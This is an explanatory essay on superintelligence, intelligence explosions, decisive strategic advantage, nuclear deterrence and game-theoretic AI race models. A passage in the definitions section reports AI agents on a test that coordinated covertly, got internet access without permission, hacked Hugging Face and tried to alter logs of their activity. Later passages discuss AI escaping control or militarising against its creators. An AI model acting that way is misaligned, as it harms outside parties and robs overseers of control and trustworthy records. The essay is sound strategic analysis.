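# Superintelligence, Military Competition and International Coordination

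## What is superintelligence, and why do strategists write about it?

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a military campaign. Nobody has built it. Mathematicians and philosophers have written about the prospect since the 1960s. Since about 2009, researchers in AI, philosophy and, increasingly, the study of war and deterrence have also written about how the prospect affects rivalry between states. They want to know whether the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, whether fear of that outcome could cause a reckless competition or a war, and what governments could do about it beforehand.

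### The basic terms

Most discussion of superintelligence starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. A chess program only plays chess, whereas an AGI could both draft a contract and repair a power company's software. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

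The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems can improve AI. Suppose an AI system needs a year to design a better one, the better one designs its own successor in six months, and that successor designs the next in three. Researchers call this kind of rapid, self-reinforcing rise an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, and their companies are among those that build the most capable systems. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff of minutes, hours or days "fast" and one of months or years "moderate". Governments would have time to negotiate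 treaties and pass new laws during a takeoff that lasted decades, but they could do very little during one that lasted a weekend.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations or chips. It matters to states because it determines how many AI workers they can run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

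Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A small early sign of it came in July 2026, when OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 AI agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity. People could still shut the agents down, so the episode fell well short of loss of control.

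The last term, the security dilemma, is much older than AI. It arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe, and they respond in kind. For example, a country that fears an attack builds missile defences. Its neighbour relies on missiles to deter that country, so it builds more of them, and neither ends up safer.

### Why faster research matters more than a new weapon

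Armies already use AI in drones, targeting and cyber operations, but better versions of these are not strategists' main worry. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that a country slightly behind in drones can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. A single new weapon rarely upsets the balance between leading militaries, and rivals usually have time to copy or counter it.

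An intelligence explosion would speed up the development of every new weapon and countermeasure. If AI made one country's research ten times faster, a rival six months behind on the calendar would be five years behind in research, and it would stay behind until its own explosion began. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many technological generations was much more likely to let a country safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of any one generation. Later writers call a lead large enough to dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) likewise treats superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation.

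This argument is weak at the step from research to power. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes anything. Before a better missile interceptor can be used, someone has to obtain the materials, build the factory, test the product and train the crews, and an AI that designs ten times faster does not make those steps ten times faster. The argument is therefore strongest for software. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as the place where a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which seems right, since a new cyberweapon needs no factory.

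Strategists also care about superintelligence because a rival's laboratory is a security problem even if the rival has no hostile intent. A nuclear weapon is dangerous almost entirely because it might be used, but superintelligence could also cause a catastrophe during development if its developers lose control of it. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that merely building AI capable of an intelligence explosion puts every state at risk, whether from an accident or from the builder's later dominance.

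### From a mathematician's speculation to the security institutions

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he did not mean this prediction as a reason to hold back.

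Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a wide public, in 1993 and 2005. A small research group, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), was largely responsible for turning attention to its dangers and politics. The group's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk for the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which put AI alongside more familiar threats to humanity. Some authors wanted regulation to slow the field down, and their critics answered that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, as it had sometimes defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation. Yudkowsky's colleague Carl Shulman took up the role of states in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), where he examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. In the 2011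 abstract, written with Armstrong, he argues that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than they gained from nuclear treaties, because an uncontrolled race threatens all of them. They would also find it harder to agree on a treaty and check compliance, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the subject much of its present vocabulary and a far larger readership, but it remained a topic for philosophers and a few AI researchers for most of the next decade. By 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the American military, set up an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. With the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, it commissioned a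 set of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Its contributors debate, among other things, whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance at all.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

One common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, in the working time of a human expert. In 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks of a few seconds. By September 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, they could complete tasks that take experts hours to days. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known time horizon measurements, but its test tasks only go up to 16 hours of human work and it does not vouch for estimates beyond that. Ord (2026) cautions in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a system with an unlimited time horizon would be perfectly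 reliable at routine professional computer work but might still learn slowly or lack originality.

A second set of figures concerns AI's role in building AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. These self-reported figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster AI improves as a result, which matters more here. Chan and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the productivity gains had not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. They also mention that GPT-6, OpenAI's leading model, still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete,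 though sometimes only after days of work.

Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will advance. At the early end, Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI carries out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. At the late end, a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. These forecasts concern different milestones. Rendall and colleagues also note that estimates have shortened quickly in recent years and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. The gap still matters a great deal for policy, because a government preparing for 2028 has to work with roughly the leaders, chip factories and treaties it has now.

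### Will there be an intelligence explosion?

Much of the strategic argument rests on the expectation that AI research will speed up sharply once AI does it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes one of the most careful cases against this expectation. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18, whereas a quantity that doubles every two years takes twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that experience counts against it. Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also limit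 growth, since if nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit and the last tenth does not speed up, the whole runs at most ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction.

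That last point is weaker than it looks. As Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is linear in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed unit of intelligence to settle which description is right. People who predict exponential growth in intelligence also need to explain what exactly is growing.

Economists who model an intelligence explosion account for ideas getting harder to find. In their models, better AI amounts to more and faster researchers, but each advance takes more research than the last. The balance between these effects depends on the returns to research effort, *r*. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at a steady rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, with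 central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

It is a large assumption that nothing else would get in the way. The data behind the estimates are thin, and improving software requires experiments, which need compute. If useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software advances alone cannot produce an explosion. If small experiments are a good enough guide to large systems, software advances alone might be enough. Nobody has the data to settle this yet, and the companies hold much of the data that would help.

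Ord adds a constraint that most of the models leave out: the time it takes to go once around the loop. The usual equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{p}$$

where *A* is capability, *k* is a constant and *p* sets how strongly present capability feeds further growth. (The exponent *p* is a different quantity from *r*, though both have their threshold at 1.) With *p* above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each slightly better AI went straight back to work on itself. Real generations take time. If every cycle took half as long as the one before, starting from a year, endless cycles would fit into two years. If no cycle can take less than three months, which is roughly the length of a large training run today, only four fit into a year and the curve can never become vertical, however big each step is. Developers can shorten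 the loop by improving a model after its main training, though probably not without limit. Ord finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a much faster exponential than today's, and flatten out at some ceiling, perhaps one that hardware or training data sets well below the limits of intelligence itself.

Together, these objections make a takeoff of hours or days look unlikely, but they weaken the strategic worry much less. Thorstad disputes the prospect of a machine orders of magnitude more intelligent than a human, whereas Shulman and Armstrong need only a leader who gets several generations of technology ahead before the rival can respond. Ord doubts that growth would be infinite, but he warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. A sceptic about the strategic claim has to show that the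 speed-up would be small, that rivals would quickly share in it, or that factories and armies could not keep up with it.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three groups of experts. The first expects whoever builds superintelligence first to dominate everyone else, and the second expects humanity to lose control of it. These two groups largely agree about the pace of progress but disagree about whether anyone could stay in charge. The third group, whose views are more varied, expects AI to replace a great deal of human labour without overturning the military balance, in large part because it expects slower progress.

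## Could the first country to build superintelligence dominate the rest?

Some policy writers now state as fact that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The reasoning comes largely from chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where it is an argument with several steps, any of which could fail.

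### From a lead to dominance

The argument is that the first country to build superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term Bostrom coined. A project with this advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a state, an alliance, a world body or an AI, and it could run everything or interfere very little. A country could also have the advantage and choose not to use it.

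The argument starts with the lag between the leading project and the next one. In Bostrom's historical examples, this lag was usually a few months to a few years, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group on his book. How much such a lag helps the leader depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, the leader finishes before the follower begins. If it is longer, both are in takeoff at once, but if progress speeds up along the way, a follower that started only slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

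Other factors can widen or narrow the gap between the leading project and its rivals. Ideas may spread between projects, a government may regulate the leader or seize its gains, and staying ahead may become easier or harder as the lead grows. The leader could also face less disloyalty from AI workers than human organisations face from their staff.

Companies build today's leading AI systems, but a government could take control of a company's project. Bostrom distinguishes the people who build a technology from those who control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators, but the American government controlled what they made. Bostrom expects a government that sees a takeoff coming to nationalise any promising project on its territory. However, intelligence agencies could miss the signs, or politicians could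 ignore them. Roosevelt remained sceptical about the atomic bomb even after the project had reached its full scale.

### One lead, three takeoffs

Suppose that country A is six months ahead of country B. During takeoff, each country's AI research output grows a thousandfold at a steady rate, which takes about ten doublings, and B follows the same path as A six months later. When A finishes, the ratio of its output to B's is

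$$1000^{L/T}$$

where *L* is the lag and *T* is the length of the takeoff. If the takeoff is shorter than the lag, B has not started and the ratio is the full 1,000.

| Length of takeoff | Where B is when A finishes | A's research output compared with B's |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Five months from starting | 1,000 times |
| Two years | Six months from finishing | About 5.6 times |
| Twenty years | Six months from finishing | About 1.2 times |

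The middle row assumes steady growth, which probably understates A's lead. If each doubling took a fifth less time than the one before, with the total still two years, half of the doublings would fall in the last six months and A would finish about 33 times ahead. Growth could also slow down. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, mention the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that progress in intelligence may follow a logarithmic law, in which case B would gain on A. The dispute about the intelligence explosion is partly about which of these curves is right.

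In all three rows of the example, B finishes its takeoff six months after A. Faster takeoff gives A a much larger lead, but the lead does not last any longer. If both countries level off at the same ceiling, A has six months to use its advantage or to stop B from catching up.

### Would the lead survive?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubts that one group could get so far ahead. In a guest contribution to Grace's notes, he argues that new technologies normally spread because their inventors gain more by selling them widely than by hoarding them. He adds that even a small group with a technological edge does less research than the rest of the world combined. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

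This is a good argument against a start-up taking over the world, but a weaker one against a superpower. The United States accounts for roughly a quarter of world output. To outproduce all other countries combined, it would only need to increase its output a little more than threefold relative to theirs.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more. He thinks that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been thirty years earlier, though he notes that he is not a historian. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years would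 be equivalent to a thirty-year lead at the historical pace.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leader starts a year ahead, but spying, leaks and sales cut the lead to six months. That would equal 5 to 50 years of Industrial Revolution progress (Kokotajlo gives 15 to 150, which looks like a mistake). By his standard, six months is enough only if progress is at least sixty times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution.

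Kokotajlo also explains how a project could stay ahead without doing more research than everyone else. Suppose the rest of the world makes 90 discoveries a year and publishes them all, while the leader makes 10 and keeps them secret. After a year, the leader can use 100 discoveries and everyone else only 90, and the gap grows by 10 each year. But this depends on the others continuing to publish, which seems doubtful once their governments believe world domination is at stake. The others could share discoveries among themselves and shut the leader out. Kokotajlo replies that such coalitions would be hard to run, because AI progress depends on a few very talented people talking face to face.

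Kokotajlo's one-year lead is an assumption about what is normal for well-funded technology projects. The real lead is hard to measure. A common approach is to compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with the best open ones, which anyone can download. This gives an idea of how fast others can match what a company has released, but much less of an idea about the systems it keeps to itself, which are the kind Kokotajlo's leader would be hoarding.

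Espionage has a mixed record. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to make a bomb. A stolen AI model would be easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because it would run at once if the thief had enough chips, while a bomb also requires plutonium and somewhere to produce it. In the one-month takeoff above, a copy stolen a week before the end would be about five times weaker than the finished system. But the thief could continue developing it, so A's lead would shrink from six months to a week.

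### What would it take to cancel a nuclear deterrent?

A lead that survived all this would still have to contend with nuclear weapons. A nuclear deterrent rests on a secure second strike, which means that enough weapons would survive any attack to destroy the attacker's cities. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that AI is very unlikely to change this. (He uses "AGI" broadly, to cover everything from present systems to superintelligence.)

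Fearon argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the American population and a minuscule economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger one. On this view, even if superintelligence made a country's economy ten times larger, that country still couldn't conquer North Korea safely.

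Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. Their examples include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and much better drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would escape nuclear retaliation and could do as it liked with its rivals. Several of the possible superweapons they list could in principle provide such a monopoly.

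**Finding submarines and mobile launchers.** AI might make the oceans "transparent" by revealing where every submarine is, and might locate every missile launcher that moves by road. To eliminate a rival's deterrent, the attacker would have to find all of them at about the same time and destroy them before any could fire. Suppose the rival has 100 hidden launchers with one warhead each, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all 100 is 37%.

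Fearon adds that the attacker could not know its odds even this well. Thousands of steps involving sensors, missiles and crews would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation under real conditions. The rival can also make the search harder with decoys, keep bombers in the air, or move its submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any possible computer. But results of that kind often rule out a perfect answer while leaving room for a good approximation, which might be enough for an attacker willing to risk losing a few cities.

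A missile shield would have to stop practically every warhead, since one that stopped 99% of 1,000 warheads would still let about ten through. It would also have to deal with hypersonic missiles, which can change course unpredictably, and with weapons that don't arrive by missile. Russia's worry about American missile defences seems to be part of why it developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, and that a state could use the same routes to hide small nuclear devices near an enemy's cities. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

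An attacker could use a cyberattack to stop the order to retaliate from being sent or carried out. The cyberattack would have to disable every part of the command system, including parts with no connection to outside networks, for long enough to allow a physical attack or the overthrow of the government. Fearon recommends stricter separation from networks, and strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. The defender does not need advanced AI for either. Fearon offers no defense against an AI that can brainwash or blackmail the officers, but he doubts that one will exist.

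Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a "fog of war machine", which would use elaborate deceptions to hide an attacker's intentions. It could help an attack come as a surprise, but it would not destroy any weapons.

Fearon mostly considers these capabilities separately, but they would be more dangerous together. If a first strike had a 99% chance of destroying each of the 100 launchers, adding a shield that stopped 90% of the remaining warheads would raise the chance that none got through from 37% to 90%. That assumes that failures are independent and that the figures are known, which they would not be. Even so, most leaders would presumably refuse a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city in a war they had started.

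Fearon's case against a strategic monopoly seems strong, at least where a rival has well-hidden forces and time to adapt. He says that his conclusion depends on how a state deploys its weapons, and he grants that the countermeasures could themselves be dangerous. For example, missiles that take no instructions after launch are safe from hackers but can't be recalled.

Fearon's argument does much less to rule out dominance below the nuclear level. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest would have to rely on conventional forces or a nuclear ally. Even a nuclear state can credibly threaten nuclear war only over interests that matter a great deal to it. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take marginal territory, and that one side's conventional forces would gain a large advantage, at least for a while, if only that side could disable the other's military networks. But on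 balance he expects AI to favour the defender in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance makes them easier to hit.

Fearon objects that if one assumes superintelligence can do anything that physics permits, one can always invent a threat that no policy could meet. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who has to advise a government, but it does not show that unforeseen weapons are impossible, and a much more capable AI is the most likely source of them.

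### Factories, sabotage and slower routes

A country's lead could also end before its research produces usable weapons. If AI cut the time to design a missile interceptor from four years to a month, but building and deploying it still took six years, a rival six months behind would finish its own takeoff long before the interceptor was ready. Fearon therefore suspects that the largest military gains will go to whichever country best reorganises its arms industry. He thinks a country's ability to do this depends more on its government and society than on its AI.

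The delay might be shorter if machines already did most of the manufacturing. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) thinks companies may have automated much of it by the time general AI arrives. Otherwise, the obvious way for a leader to use six months is to attack the follower's AI project with software. Turchin and Denkenberger list simple methods, including erasing hard drives, inserting errors into a rival's code, and disrupting its researchers' work with late-night calls.

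Covert sabotage is a problem for Fearon's argument, because a nuclear deterrent protects a laboratory much less well than a capital. The Perry World House and RAND collection points out that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to punish. Even if it did, it would have to threaten nuclear war over corrupted files. The leading country might therefore extend its six-month lead without defeating its rival's nuclear forces. But the rival would still have those forces, so sabotage alone would not give the leading country a strategic monopoly.

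A leader might also gain power without a fast takeoff. Sotala describes four ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three are sudden: an intelligence explosion, a "speed explosion" in which machines design ever faster machines, and the discovery of an algorithm that makes far better use of existing computers. The fourth is gradual. Businesses and governments hand over more and more tasks because AI does them more cheaply, until AI runs large parts of society.

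Sotala writes about AI systems, not states, but a similar process could happen between countries. A country whose AI ran other countries' banks, ports and power grids would have great influence over them. This could happen even if takeoff were gradual, lasting twenty years, and the leader were never more than 1.2 times ahead in research, as long as customers found it hard to switch. However, the other countries would see it happening and have years to find another supplier or build their own systems. Governments that already distrust the leader would probably do so. Its smaller allies seem more likely to end up dependent.

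Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, also questions whether an AI needs to be superintelligent to be this dangerous. Great skill in one crucial area, such as cyberwarfare, biological weapons or the manipulation of people, might be enough. He introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for the ability to cause a global catastrophe, with ten million or more deaths, without necessarily being able to rule the world. But this ability alone would not let a state dominate others. The largest nuclear powers have for decades been able to kill tens of millions of people, and they still cannot control one another.

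### Would the winner take over?

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, one of the creators of game theory, advocated threatening or launching a first strike on the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The US government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, and Stalin rejected the plan.

Bostrom gives several reasons why people who could take over the world might not do it. States are cautious, and few would risk all their territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. They also follow moral rules and social roles, and they know that revolutions rarely turn out as planned. Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the remaining twenty-five. Finally, conquering the world by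 nuclear war would have been horrific even for the side with all the bombs.

Superintelligence would mainly change how much harm a country had to do to dominate the rest. Bostrom imagines a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, or could persuade most of their people to lay down their arms. A first strike would then be much more tempting. He suggests that if the country went on to set up a fair and representative world government, it might be hard to find a convincing moral objection. But the other countries would have to trust its promise in advance, with no way to enforce it. An AI that acted for itself might have none of the inhibitions that discourage countries from striking first.

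Turchin and Denkenberger argue that self-improving AI will tend to become military AI whatever its original purpose. They define militarisation as acquiring a strategy for winning and the means to kill an opponent or to change its will without negotiating. In their view, an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth, or have no time limit, will eventually come into conflict with whoever could stop it: its creators, governments, other AI projects or other AIs. It will therefore need a way to defeat them. They think this applies even to a benevolent AI, because it would have to be able to act everywhere to protect everyone from hostile AIs.

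In their view, the AI's owners would push in the same direction. An AI that cooperated with its creators would get their help and make fewer enemies, while one that rebelled early would have to escape them and improve itself at the same time. Projects whose AI cooperated would therefore tend to win, and the owners most interested in using AI to gain power over the outside world are likely to be militaries.

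The kind of militarisation depends on the speed of the takeoff and the number of rivals. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random times within one year, the typical gap between successes would be about eight hours. If the takeoff is fast, the winner might need only subtle methods, such as hacking. A slow takeoff could produce several AIs of similar strength, which would invest more in ordinary destructive weapons.

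The argument about the AI's own goals is weaker because it assumes goals without limits, which an AI trained to carry out tasks for customers may not have. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI without the goal of world domination would probably have little effect on global events. This seems wrong, because an obedient AI could transform an economy or an army for its owner. Their argument about the owners is more convincing. They note that private companies lead the field, but that armed forces have quickly taken over promising research before, as they did with rockets, computers and nuclear physics in the 1940s. A government that feared its rivals would want military uses for superintelligence even if the AI had no goals of its own.

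### The conditions for dominance

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that AI could give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage as a premise that needs its own defence. For the first country to build superintelligence to dominate all the others, the following would have to be true together:

1. **AI speeds up research greatly, and does so quickly compared with the leader's lag.** With a lag of six months, a takeoff of weeks would be ample and one of two years might be enough. With a takeoff of twenty years, the country would have to gain its power by a slower route, such as making others dependent on its AI.
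2. **The lead survives theft, imitation and cooperation among rivals.** A single theft of the finished system could remove most of it.
3. **The country turns its research into usable power before the follower catches up, or prevents the follower from catching up.** This is most plausible for cyberweapons and least plausible for anything that needs new factories.
4. **That power defeats every means of nuclear retaliation, or achieves the country's aims without provoking it.** This is the most doubtful condition where the rival has well-hidden forces. It falls away for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally, so dominance over many states is a good deal more likely than dominance over all of them.
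5. **Its leaders are willing to use the advantage and stay united while they do.** The United States did not try to make its nuclear monopoly permanent by force, but the attempt would have cost far more than a bloodless disarmament.
6. **The country keeps control of its AI.** If it does not, the AI may gain the decisive strategic advantage, and the country that built it will be in the same position as everyone else.

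## Why would rational rivals cut corners on safety?

A country that lost control of its own superintelligence would suffer along with everyone else, so even a selfish government has a reason to be careful. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when a government would take the risk anyway. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can do better by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If the whole audience at a concert stands up to see, no one can get a better view by sitting down alone, even though everyone would be more comfortable if they all sat.

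### Trading safety for speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's safety level affects the risk.

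A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity measures how much worse losing is than winning, so it would be high between governments that expect the winner to dominate the loser, even if they don't hate each other.

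Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can only win by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth just under *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

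$$s(1-e) \ge s-\Delta, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could then win with a safety level of just under 0.3, which is worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3, because it gives the follower a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5.

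Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety, then average the risk over all possible leads. For two teams with µ and enmity both equal to 1, the average risk is 67%. This matches the formula, because two random numbers between 0 and 1 are a third apart on average, so the average safety level is a third and the average risk is two thirds.

The leader cuts corners because the follower might otherwise win, although the follower never wins in this equilibrium. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader could choose complete safety if the follower made an enforceable promise not to overtake. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the follower would gain nothing from the promise, because the leader's success is worthless to it.

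### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. They thought the first was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
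|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The maximum capability µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if capabilities range from 0 to 0.5 and a small one if they range from 0 to 10. A higher µ always lowers the risk or leaves it the same. The technology largely determines µ, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where skipping precautions gives little advantage.

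Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer together. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

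Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team that has no idea whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would change the outcome. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning about their rivals' can raise or lower the risk. The danger comes from races where every team is weak if teams know only their own capabilities, and from races where the top two are close if they know everyone's. When skill matters a lot, a close race is more likely than one in which every team is weak, so knowing everyone's capabilities is more dangerous. But it is safer when skill matters less and enmity is moderate, as in the bottom row of the table.

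### Does knowing a rival's progress help?

In the model above, the team with the higher score always wins. Real research also depends on luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this in a model of two states. If a state's score is higher than its rival's by *d*, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)}$$

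The number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a lead in score affects the chance of winning. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 86% when *m* is 6 and over 99% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck no longer affects the outcome and the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety raises the chance of winning by more. They also find that public information is often safer than private information, so the earlier warning about knowing too much does not always apply. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut back drastically on safety. When a race depends heavily on luck, even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, so the reduced competition between distant rivals matters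 more. In the paper's plotted example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above 6.

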